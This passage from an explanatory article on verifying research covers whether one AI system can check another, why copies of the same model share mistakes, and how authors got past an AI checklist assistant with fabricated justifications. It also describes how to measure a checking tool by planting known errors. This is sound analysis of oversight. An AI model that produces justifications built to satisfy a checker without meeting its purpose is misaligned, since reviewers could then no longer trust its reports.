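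Nobody has yet tested whether such maps catch more errors, and keeping one up to date would take time. Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that a polished diagram could make a weak argument look strong, and that a tick beside an item could hide a superficial check. Large collaborations with many AI contributions would probably gain the most from a map. A short list would be enough for a three-person project with sixty mice.

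### Can one AI system check another?

The obvious way to increase capacity is to have AI do the checking, which makes sense for some tasks. A program could have divided every curve in Schön's papers by every other curve to look for constant ratios, which would have been very tedious for a person. An AI agent can rerun an analysis, look up 50 references or compare each quotation with its source. All these tasks involve comparing a claim with something outside the text.

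Asking a second model whether the first one's answer looks right is a much weaker check. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that agreement between AI agents is not independent evidence if they rely on the same sources, methods or earlier outputs. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to share mistakes, and in experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams in which agents reviewed copies of themselves did not reliably do better. Models from different companies may share fewer errors, and when three of them supply the same reference, it is usually real. But all three could still repeat a popular misconception, and their agreement cannot show whether a number in a spreadsheet came from a blood sample.

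People can also learn to satisfy an AI checker without doing what it is meant to ensure. You et al. cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, in which an AI assistant helped authors complete a checklist about their papers. Compliance improved, but authors could get past the assistant with fabricated justifications. You et al. recommend using AI to test the evidence, for example by running the code, rather than to imitate human reviewers' scores and comments.

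It is also hard to know how far to trust a particular tool. Dougherty and Kiesler note the lack of shared benchmarks for how often AI tools verify research claims correctly or misjudge earlier work. A group can make its own rough measurement by planting known errors, such as ten altered values in a copy of the spreadsheet, and counting how many the tool finds.

A human who checks after the AI may become less attentive, as the students working after the robot seem to have done. As a precaution, the person can examine a random sample of the originals before seeing the AI's verdict, then compare their findings with it. This loses some of the time the AI saved, but it keeps the human check independent. If the person finds an error that the AI missed, the AI may have missed others in the items the person didn't sample.
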